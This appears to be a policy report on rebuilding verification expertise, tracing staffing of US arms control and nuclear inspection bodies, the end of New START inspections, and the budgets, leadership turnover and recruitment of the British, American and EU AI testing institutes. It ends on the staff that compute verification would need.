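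Schwartz and Wier also hoped that a larger portfolio would make the under secretary harder to ignore. Presidents of both parties had often given important negotiations to special envoys, who sometimes disregarded the department's own experts. The new responsibilities would roughly double the under secretary's staff. Schwartz and Wier wanted the office to attract better diplomats, because the Foreign Service's networks dominate decisions in the department. This approach is nearly the reverse of Holum's, though influence and expertise are both necessary. One risk is that an under secretary who also handles drug trafficking and terrorism will have less time for arms control, where years can pass without a negotiation.

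The merger of 2005–06 left the number of posts almost unchanged, yet whole offices lost their expertise. That is a reason to take the warning about staff seriously. The 2025 plan combined a merger with deliberate job cuts, and the department sent layoff notices that summer. *Cut first, measure later* (Newhouse, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that more than a year later, the department was still spending $3.2 million every two weeks on paid leave for people who had received notices. At that rate, the leave would cost about $83 million a year.

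Experienced diplomats have also become scarcer. The Senior Foreign Service, the diplomatic equivalent of the military's generals, shrank from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*. These totals cover the whole department, so they do not show how many verification specialists left or which skills went with them, and the loss of nine people from an office of 14 could easily go unnoticed in them.

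The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (December 2026) argues that the country has lost more than an agency. It lists "trained personnel, organizational routines, and professional relationships" among the things a government needs before it can negotiate. The same issue reports that China, Russia and the United States are to discuss reducing nuclear risks, so the government may need trained personnel soon.

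In July 2026 Democratic members of Congress promoted a bill that would let Foreign Service officers whom the administration had pushed out rejoin without retaking the entrance test (Newhouse 2026, *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say U.S. is paying the price*). The bill would help few verification specialists if the arms control bureaus were still staffed as they were in 2008, when civil servants rather than Foreign Service officers held 307 of the 350 permanent posts.

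## Can lost verification expertise be rebuilt?

Since 2008 the United States has paid for several programmes to replace the verification specialists it lost after the Cold War. These programmes have brought hundreds of young scientists into the field, but there is much less evidence that they have improved verification. Meanwhile, American inspectors have lost their main source of practice, which was inspecting Russian missile bases. They have not done so since 2020, and New START, the treaty that gave them the right to, expired in February 2026.

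### Recruiting successors

Most of the money comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories. In 2008 it started the Next Generation Safeguards Initiative, because too few people at the laboratories understood the IAEA's inspections. One branch of the initiative trains specialists for the laboratories and prepares Americans for jobs at the IAEA. It has offered recent graduates full-time posts at seven laboratories. The branch cost roughly $6.5 million a year in 2020, according to the National Academies' interim report *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021). That is about $26,000 a year for each of the roughly 250 safeguards specialists the laboratories had in 2009.

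The reviewers concentrated on a larger programme, which pays consortia of universities to do research and train students alongside the national laboratories. The University of California, Berkeley, has led the first consortium since 2011. By 2020 there were three, each receiving $5 million a year. The consortium led by the University of Michigan linked 14 universities with 13 national laboratories and expected to involve at least 200 students, according to the university's *Nuclear nonproliferation* (2019). Every funded student has to spend at least one summer at a national laboratory, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

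*Educating the Next Generation of Nuclear Experts* (Vujic and Goldblum, 2021) reports the Berkeley group's results after ten years. NNSA gave the National Academies similar figures for all the consortia combined.

| | Berkeley-led consortium | All consortia |
|---|---|---|
| People supported | 551 | At least 250 undergraduates and more than 500 graduate students |
| Degrees | 311 | 440 |
| Doctorates among them | 114 | 169 |
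| Relevant jobs | 131 people had worked in a national laboratory or elsewhere in government | More than 115 in national laboratories and 135 elsewhere in nonproliferation |

Vujic and Goldblum report that about 43% of the Berkeley group's alumni were working in a laboratory or elsewhere in government in early 2021. Only 131 of the group's 551 people had ever held such a job, so the 43% must be a share of at most about 305 alumni. Many of the others were presumably still studying. Across all the consortia, about 15% of the students had gone to a national laboratory, or roughly a dozen a year. That is a useful number for a speciality of a few hundred people, though it is tiny relative to the tens of thousands the laboratories employ.

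The Berkeley group received $50 million over the ten years, or about $380,000 for each person who took a laboratory or government job. The money also paid for research, including 364 peer-reviewed papers, and some of the students would have joined a laboratory anyway. The National Academies complained that NNSA had set no targets and had no comparison with the years before the consortia, so it was hard to tell whether the consortia were meeting the need. The summary of the National Academies' final report, *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2023), repeated the complaint.

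The laboratories must also take most of the mentors' time from existing projects. NNSA gave them $1 million a year in total to help manage the scheme, but nothing for the mentoring. If newcomers learn mainly from experienced colleagues, as the Chiles Commission reported in 1999, not funding the mentoring is a false economy.

Some specialities have gained much more than others. The Air Force centre that monitors foreign nuclear tests told the reviewers it was worried that expertise in this work might not last. The Michigan group does some seismology, but far less than earlier programmes did. Data scientists are hard to recruit because they can earn so much in industry. In 2019 a new graduate could expect to earn about $189,000 a year in pay and shares as a software engineer at Google, and a shortage of qualified people was hampering one of NNSA's largest data analysis projects.

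A recruit's training may also have little to do with verification. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one student in the Berkeley group spent the summer of 2024 there studying the strength of 3D-printed stainless steel for advanced reactors, and later joined the staff. The laboratory gained a scientist who knows nuclear materials, but she would need more training before she could work as an inspector.

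NNSA's graduate fellowships place people in government offices. A poster from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) describes a 2025–26 fellow with a doctorate in chemistry who judged research proposals and helped to oversee projects on detecting foreign weapons programmes. That experience teaches a scientist how the government chooses which research to fund, but not how to measure plutonium in someone else's factory.

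The consortia have at least lasted. NNSA told the reviewers that members of Congress value university money spent in their districts, and that universities without a grant ask their representatives to expand the programme. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency never had this kind of support in so many districts. NNSA (2024) announced $50 million for two consortia, led by the University of Tennessee and the Georgia Institute of Technology, and NNSA (2025) awarded the Berkeley group another $25 million over five years.

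### Practice without a treaty

Analysts looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme benefit from having worked in the kind of plant it would use. The United States has closed nearly all the places where they could get this experience. It shut its last plutonium production reactors in 1987 and its last American-owned enrichment plant in 2013, and the people who worked in them are retiring.

NNSA has responded with test beds, sites where researchers can try out instruments on real materials and processes. At Oak Ridge, they study the traces that a working reactor and a nearby processing centre give off. In Nevada, they set off underground explosions and record the signals, and at Idaho National Laboratory they process plutonium. Other government agencies can use the sites for free, and one NNSA office has trained inspection teams at a test bed. NNSA also began a stewardship programme to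 maintain the facilities, science and staff that this work needs. The programme's budget grew from $22.5 million in 2020 to $60 million in 2021.

Test beds give young scientists practice, much as daily earthquakes did for seismologists. But the people running them usually know what is going on inside, and nobody there has much reason to deceive a visitor. The National Academies therefore suggested that NNSA consider red-teaming, in which some staff play an opponent and try to defeat the others' methods.

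American inspectors kept up their skills through training between START I, which expired in December 2009, and New START, which took effect in February 2011. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ready to START Inspections* reported that they had trained hard for months and were waiting for inspections to begin. But that gap lasted only 14 months, and the inspectors were practicing a skill they had learned on real bases. They already knew Russian systems well enough that officials cited this as one reason the new treaty needed fewer inspections. After a much longer gap, most of the people in training would never have seen a real base.

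### Rehearsing a warhead's dismantlement

No treaty has yet required inspectors to confirm that a country has dismantled a nuclear warhead, so exercises are the only way to learn how. To keep participants from accidentally learning a real warhead's secrets, Britain and Norway swapped roles in their 2009 exercise. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, Britain played the inspecting country, and a cobalt source stood in for the plutonium in a mock bomb. The swap also meant that British weapons specialists had to work as visitors whose access the host controlled.

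The United States and Britain ran a warhead dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011. Danielle Hauck and Iain Russell reviewed it in a 2016 Los Alamos paper, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* summarises. One team played the host, whose warheads were being dismantled, and the other played the monitors, who had to confirm the dismantlement. The monitors' work included checking that nobody had rigged the equipment (authentication) and recommending which devices the two sides should use.

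The teams soon came into conflict over authentication. The monitors did not expect to have to explain why they were doing particular checks or had rejected a device. The host team expected an equal say, because a badly handled check could make an honest dismantlement look unproven. The monitors found the host team's questions intrusive and controlling. When they dismissed them, the host team became less sure that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

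Hauck and Russell attribute the friction to different expectations, rather than to a faulty instrument or a careless inspector. Both positions were reasonable, since monitors who explain every check may show a dishonest host which ones to defeat, while a host who cannot question the checks risks a false accusation. This quarrel was between close allies with no treaty at stake, and the same quarrel between rivals could do far more harm. Negotiators could prevent it by agreeing in advance who may question what, and an exercise is a cheap way to discover that they need such rules.

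In 2015, the United States and Britain joined with Norway and Sweden to form the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. The State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, started a larger one, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, for states with and without nuclear weapons. The National Academies judged both partnerships, and the joint work with Britain, to be productive for testing methods. But NNSA had not always given its laboratories enough support to participate fully in the larger partnership.

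Negotiators can also rehearse. The Vienna workshop that Mayhew and colleagues organised drew participants from every United Nations regional group, including some from states with nuclear weapons. It is too recent to know whether three days of practice will help in a real negotiation.

A bigger weakness is that Russia and China have been missing from the technical work. The National Academies found no lasting joint research on verification methods that involved either country. American scientists have therefore practised mostly with friendly countries, and the Russian specialists who measured explosions beside them in 1988 have had no regular way to pass on that experience.

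### What maintaining warheads shows

The weapons programme is a useful test of whether demanding work can keep experts after their main activity stops. Since nuclear testing ended in 1992, the laboratories have relied on supercomputers and smaller experiments to judge whether warheads still work. CSIS's *Maintaining the Real Nuclear Deterrent*, written in about 2016, argues that in many ways scientists understand warheads better than they did when they were testing them. By then, no laboratory director had reported a need to resume testing in the yearly letters to the president. But very few people with test experience still worked at the laboratories, and their old equipment was rusting in the Nevada desert.

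The programme therefore largely lost the skill of testing warheads, which nobody used, but kept up the skill of assessing them through daily work. It still lost many of its computing specialists in the 2000s.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has recruited well more recently. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future*, a 2026 paper that NNSA funded, puts the workforce of the agency and its laboratories and plants at about 62,000. Only about 18% were eligible to retire, and more than half had been at their site for less than five years. A 2022 RAND study cited in the paper found too few mid-career staff across much of the wider nuclear workforce. The hiring freeze of the 1990s probably contributed, because the people the laboratories didn't hire then would be in their fifties now. A laboratory with money and interesting problems can hire many capable beginners within a few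 years, but it will still lack the experienced staff who should have been training them.

Verification research has rarely had that kind of steady support. The National Academies recommended making arms control verification a permanent core of NNSA's research, whatever treaties were in force or under negotiation. They also wanted a test bed where university, industry and foreign scientists could safely try methods on real warhead materials.

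### Has verification improved?

In the final report of the same review, the National Academies called American capabilities significant and were largely impressed by the research, but found that the monitoring agencies could not meet all their requirements. The agencies put urgent threats first and neglected ones that might emerge later. Maintenance of their computers and measuring systems was "currently lacking". The interim report had also found that coordination between agencies depended on personal relationships, which made it "fragile and transient". When an official retires, the government can therefore lose a link between agencies as well as a specialist.

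Detection of nuclear tests has improved. According to the National Academies, the worldwide monitoring network was close to complete by 2023, and North Korea's underground tests had given analysts real explosions to study. Analysts learned to tell explosions from earthquakes using seismic waves recorded at regional distances, and to combine seismic readings with satellite measurements of ground movement. Very small explosions remain hard to detect and measure.

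Progress on warhead verification has been slower. Research with Britain made it much easier to detect plutonium passing through a gate, but inspectors also need to detect highly enriched uranium and high explosives. Practical methods of confirming that an object is a warhead were still not mature in 2023, fourteen years after Doyle and Meek described the problem as unsolved. The consortia trained hundreds of students in that time. The students' degrees and job offers are good evidence of recruitment, but they don't show that test detection improved while warhead confirmation lagged.

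A better measure is whether new methods reach the people who need them. The interim report cites a 2017 study of 91 NNSA projects by Congress's auditors. Researchers had handed over the technology from 33 projects to users, who had put 17 into service. Those 17 are fewer than one in five of the 91 projects, although some of the others were meant for future needs. NNSA generally pays for early research and expects the user to pay for turning it into working equipment, but the Air Force's test monitors had little money for this. The IAEA has fared better because one NNSA office is responsible for developing equipment to the point where the IAEA can accept it.

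### The end of New START

New START allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. The United States and Russia stopped them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States gave notice in August 2022 that it intended to resume inspections, Russia refused. JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022) reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov called the notice "an outright provocation" and complained that Western sanctions made it unreasonably difficult for Russia to inspect American sites.

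President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. In June, the United States barred Russian inspections and revoked the inspectors' visas, The Washington Times (2023) reported. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) accused Russia of continuing to block inspections and of withholding data and notifications the treaty required. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, the United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally.

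By then almost six years had passed without an inspection. At 18 inspections a year, American teams had missed more than a hundred chances to practise on real Russian bases.

There seems to be no public account of what became of the American inspectors. They worked for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which also rigorously selected its own interpreters and trained them until they qualified. Many American inspectors under earlier treaties were military officers on temporary postings. If New START teams also served for about three years, two full groups have served and left since 2020, and hardly anyone now in the job has inspected a Russian missile. The agency may have kept some veterans as civilians or instructors, which would matter a great deal because they could teach the others.

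Gross, in *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, argues that nuclear arms control treaties trained inspectors, analysts and diplomats whose skills have "no obvious peacetime substitute". Gross is largely right about inspectors, since a test bed cannot reproduce a suspicious host, but too pessimistic about analysts, who study Russian forces with or without a treaty. The US government concluded that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. It had no inspections to draw on and relied on national technical means, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

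*The Aftermath* suggests that a future agreement could work without inspectors. Each country would use satellites and other remote sensors to count the other's missile launchers and track its bombers, with some cooperation from the country being observed. This would suit the skills the United States has kept, but satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. The article also warns that budget cuts at the State Department, NNSA's nonproliferation office and the intelligence director's office have left the government less able to carry out any new agreement.

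### The dismissals of February 2025

NNSA also lost people abruptly in February 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting the federal workforce, but the administration reversed most of the dismissals within days. The Stimson Center reports that about 350 people got their jobs back, apparently a mix of recent hires, contractors and others, and that the agency has felt no lasting effects.

Even so, the agency was short of people. In a 2020 study, it concluded that it would need 2,369 federal employees by 2026, but in its 2026 budget request it aimed for 2,003, or 15% fewer. Air Force officials told the Stimson Center that experienced civilian nuclear experts had left after the 2025 cuts, creating gaps in knowledge and more work for military staff.

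Even a brief dismissal can harm recruitment. The consortia and fellowships exist to supply new employees, and some of the people dismissed that month had only just been hired. Universities need years to train their replacements, and students deciding whether to apply will have seen how little notice the government gave.

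## Which governments can test frontier AI today, and can they keep their staff?

Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test AI in late 2023. Their scientists examine frontier models, the most capable ones developers have built, often before public release. Neither country had retired AI inspectors to hire, so both institutes filled senior posts with people who had worked at AI companies. Britain's institute is now much larger. The American one still has some highly regarded testers, but it has had no permanent director since July 2026.

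The British figures below come from the AI Security Institute itself. The American figures come from IFP and from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, an AI policy publication.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department |
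| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Less than a third of UK AISI's total |
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million, plus a $10 million loan spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026 |
| Technical pay | £65,000 to £145,000 | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

UK AISI gets leading models before release because companies agree to provide them. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

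Transformer noted that the safety reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with finding none. This is an imperfect measure, since the Americans may have shared findings privately.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testers don't need a company's permission to examine it. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the American centre finished assessing it 22 days later. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of an American model released six months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. Even a small staff could assess a rival country's model within weeks if its weights were public.

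### Brussels, Beijing and the smaller institutes

The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger legal powers than its UK and US counterparts, which have to ask developers for access. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and let evaluators examine the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but that included lawyers, economists and policy officials. When the office began recruiting technology specialists in 2024, it offered fixed-term contracts, generally limited to six years, and applicants normally had to be EU citizens. It therefore recruits from a smaller pool than UK AISI does and may face the same staff turnover as the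 OPCW.

China has no single government institute for testing frontier AI. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public. These assessments focus on a model's answers, particularly on political subjects. Universities and state-backed institutes do much of the research on dangerous capabilities, and several of them formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 to work with foreign institutes. There seems to be no public count of the people in this network who can test a frontier model, so a foreign government would have trouble judging whether China had enough specialists to carry out its side of an agreement.

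Smaller countries can share some of the work. NIST lists ten members of an international network of government evaluators, including Japan, South Korea, France and Kenya. The network has published good practices for automated tests. Canada started its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which is of the same order as CAISI's ordinary budget. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. These institutes can use shared methods they could not have developed alone, but they still need people who can tell when a test has gone wrong.

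### How UK AISI recruits

UK AISI pays technical staff a civil service salary plus a technical talent allowance. AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement that closed in August 2026, gives the full scale:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
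| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of the total. It lets the institute pay a senior researcher nearly twice the base salary without changing that base. The two highest levels have the same base and differ only in the allowance. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. At the top level, this comes to about £21,600 a year, roughly half what it would be on the full £145,000.

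The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page, but policy and operations staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules. The institute therefore has a far wider choice of technical specialists than the American weapons laboratories had, since very few foreigners were allowed to do secret warhead work.

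Security vetting further limits whom the institute can hire. The careers page says that the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. The August advertisement asked for five years, though the job needed only the middle level. Some jobs need no vetting, so the institute could recruit a researcher straight from San Francisco, but it might have to wait years before giving that person its most sensitive work.

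### Who has left UK AISI?

The institute's public staff and recruitment pages give no attrition rate, vacancy rate or average length of service. The available evidence is a handful of departures by well-known people, which cannot show whether ordinary researchers stay.

Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founders, left the civil service in August 2024 (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced Oliver Ilott as head of the institute. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the appointment would strengthen ties with the intelligence agencies. The institute's careers page now describes Yarin Gal as a former research director and Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist.

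Irving came from Google DeepMind and officially started in April 2024. Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), he announced that he was leaving for family reasons, moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area and starting a non-profit research organisation. He called the institute his favourite job so far and planned to stay on as an adviser. By his account, officials gave the institute more freedom as it produced results, which reduced friction with the rest of government. He was also advertising for a successor, which gave him a reason to describe the institute favourably, but his departure doesn't look like a protest or a response to a better offer.

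The institute was advertising no technical jobs in November 2026. Its teams may have been full, or its hiring may have been limited. Without figures on vacancies and departures, outsiders can't tell whether Britain has solved its retention problem or has hired people faster than they left.

### The American centre since February 2025

The first threat to the American institute came from rules that made its newest employees the easiest to dismiss. In February 2025, two weeks after its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about 15% of its workforce. The government was targeting workers on probation, which typically lasts a year. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) explained that most of the institute's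 staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. The cuts also hit the nuclear weapons agency that month. The institute survived, but it is unclear how many of its people lost their jobs.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that earlier officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, but he left the centre responsible for evaluating models for security risks.

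In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Several outlets gave the Anthropic connection as the reason, but the government has not publicly confirmed it.

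Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that assigned a new classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rather than to CAISI. A week later, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Some in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

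At least one of the chosen agencies also had staffing problems. CISA's workforce fell 28%, from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI keep working with the security agencies and publish as much as possible (Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help outside researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models. The administration's position also has some merit, because a detailed report on how a model helps with a cyberattack could help an attacker.

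Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*), but in April the department had announced him as CAISI's next director without calling the job temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, also took over CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

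The halt on publication was only partial. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out in July, as did NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. NIST later published an item on GLM-5.3 and a draft guide to measuring how much AI increases people's abilities, open for comment until February 2027. But in an August letter, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China complained that recent evaluations had left out findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). In its AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to study those subjects.

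By the end of September the centre had been renamed CAISSI, to match Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence". Its frontier assessment and partnerships teams were not hiring, according to NIST (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on 8 November, said that officials had recently asked CAISSI to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously. The story also said that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is an overstatement given the later NIST documents.

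### What $10 million buys

ABC News put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of Britain's, while Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. The comparisons differ because only Transformer's includes the loan. At $1.30 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, or 8.6 times CAISI's ordinary $10 million. Adding the roughly $5 million that CAISI had from the loan in fiscal 2026 lowers the ratio to 5.7. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, which ended in September.

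IFP estimates that one technical specialist costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other running costs. At that rate, $10 million would cover about 29 people, leaving nothing for computing or outside contracts. A centre that size could test a few models well, but it would have trouble covering cyberattacks, biology, chemical weapons and Chinese models at once.

IFP estimates that $26 million a year would pay for a minimal version of the work that the administration's AI plan assigned to the centre, and $84 million for all of it. The larger figure is very close to Britain's budget, but IFP used UK AISI's staffing to check its estimates, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent one would be. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does. This comparison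 shows how differently the two governments prioritise the work, but not how much the United States needs to spend, because a model takes about the same effort to test in either country.

Both parties in Congress support more money for the centre, but the amount is uncertain. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 included $27 million. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and set its funding at $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount and then withdrew it. House rules limited what the committee could approve. The bill would only permit the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

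### Why specialists leave, or never apply

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed pay when he testified to Congress in July 2026, saying that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at $195,200, and UK AISI's top salary is worth about $190,000. New software engineers at Google could already expect about that much in 2019, including shares. IFP notes that the centre can pay senior researchers more through special hiring rules. Kratsios's testimony is good evidence of a recruiting problem, but it's hard to tell how large the problem is because neither government has published figures on how many candidates it loses to companies.

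Kratsios suggested "tours of duty", in which talented people would join the government for a limited time. If people stay two years on average and need one year to learn the job, only about 61% are fully trained at any time. Recruits from AI companies already know how models work, so they should need less time to learn. A short period in government may not damage their careers. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former officials and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. But those officials led AI work across federal agencies, and testers with rarer skills might have very different choices.

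The evidence for political turnover is stronger in the American case, at least for directors. Burns's removal could also deter other candidates, because the government depends on AI companies for experienced people. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, had led model alignment work at OpenAI, and several British leaders had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If a former employer's quarrel with the president can end an appointment within a week, researchers have a good reason not to leave a company and move to Washington. The public record does not show how many have stayed at their companies for this reason.

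The probation rules made the centre's posts insecure in 2025, and its weak legal position keeps them insecure. Congress has not defined the centre's duties in law, so an administration can rename it, redirect it or give its work to others. The House bill would make that harder. Transformer suggests that this stability might attract more talent. The Chiles Commission similarly thought nuclear scientists needed a clear national commitment before they would join.

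Conflict-of-interest rules probably discourage some candidates too. US law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. Researchers with shares in an AI company may have to sell them or stay away from tests of that company's models, and such recusals would seriously handicap a staff of a few dozen. The reports on Burns and Fall do not mention these rules, and there seem to be no public figures on how many candidates they deter.

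Limited access to models can make government work less attractive to researchers. Irving thinks some research is still easiest inside a company, especially if it needs full access to the newest models' inner workings. But he had overestimated the problem before joining UK AISI, and after two years there he saw far more room for independent research. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a web page section on CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why. The removal doesn't necessarily mean the agreements have ended, but it makes it harder for recruits to know which models they could test.

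### The case for closeness to the White House

Some people think reporting to the White House could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre had little influence when it was further from the White House. In 2026 the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The White House also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, without naming CAISI as a participant, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

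Johnson gives a more favourable picture in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, reporting that by July the White House was treating the centre's work as a key way to decide which models marked a large advance in cyber or other abilities. Both accounts may be accurate, since officials can value test results and still ignore the testers when they make a decision.

The White House could also find money for the centre without waiting for Congress, and could probably strengthen it within months. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that managers can move roughly 70% of it. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to IFP's minimum of $26 million would take about 2% of the money they can move.

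Britain shows that a testing body can be both well funded and close to the head of government. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute remains part of an ordinary government department, employs more than 100 technical staff and gives researchers chances to publish, so its influence doesn't depend only on her access to the prime minister.

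Critics worry that the White House might alter or suppress CAISSI's findings to suit the AI industry, and the events of 2026 make the worry reasonable. But most of the interference happened before the new reporting arrangement, so keeping the centre inside NIST had not protected it. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has called for more money and support for the centre, perhaps because a respected government test could reassure customers and lawmakers.

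To support verification, the centre must be able to give the president bad news, and other governments must believe its results. CAISSI's new link is informal, and the Super Intelligence Force Trump announced that autumn has no statutory authority either (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The link could therefore disappear even more easily than the access to the president that arms control specialists negotiated in 1999.

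## What staff would compute verification need?

The institutes that test AI models could not tell whether a rival was secretly training a larger model. Detecting that requires compute verification, which needs staff who know chips, networks and data centres. Three long technical reports explain how governments could do it, but there seems to be no detailed published estimate of how many staff they would need.

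Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated dozens of methods. A "high" rating means they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably develop the missing technology in a year. The times in this table cover both designing a method and putting it into use.

| Method | Feasibility | Time |
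|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint watch on everything entering and leaving a data centre | High | Under 2 years |
| Recognising approved work by its power use and data traffic | High | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer a signal | High | 2–4 years |
| Seals or casings that show tampering | High | 1–5 years |
| Casings that disable a chip if someone tampers with it | Medium | 1–5 years |
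| Secure processor that monitors or restricts an AI chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart call these quick estimates and have little confidence in most of them. They also write that many methods would take "thousands of people" to implement. They treat this as easy because they assume governments would be as determined as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks, so they leave most of the staffing problem unaddressed.

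The other two reports don't estimate staff numbers either. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and sorted the main unsolved problems into hardware, computer science and organisation, but didn't say how many people each would need. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin group, measures readiness in years of effort and allows five for rules on data-centre computing.

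### Counting and sealing chips

Inspectors would compare an operator's list of chips with the chips in the racks. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, they catalogue each chip's identifier and check that the site's total computing power is below the agreed limit. Seals and cameras would show whether anyone had moved a chip between visits.

They would not have to check every chip. If a share *f* of the chips is missing or fake, and inspectors examine *n* chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one is

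1 − (1 − f)^n

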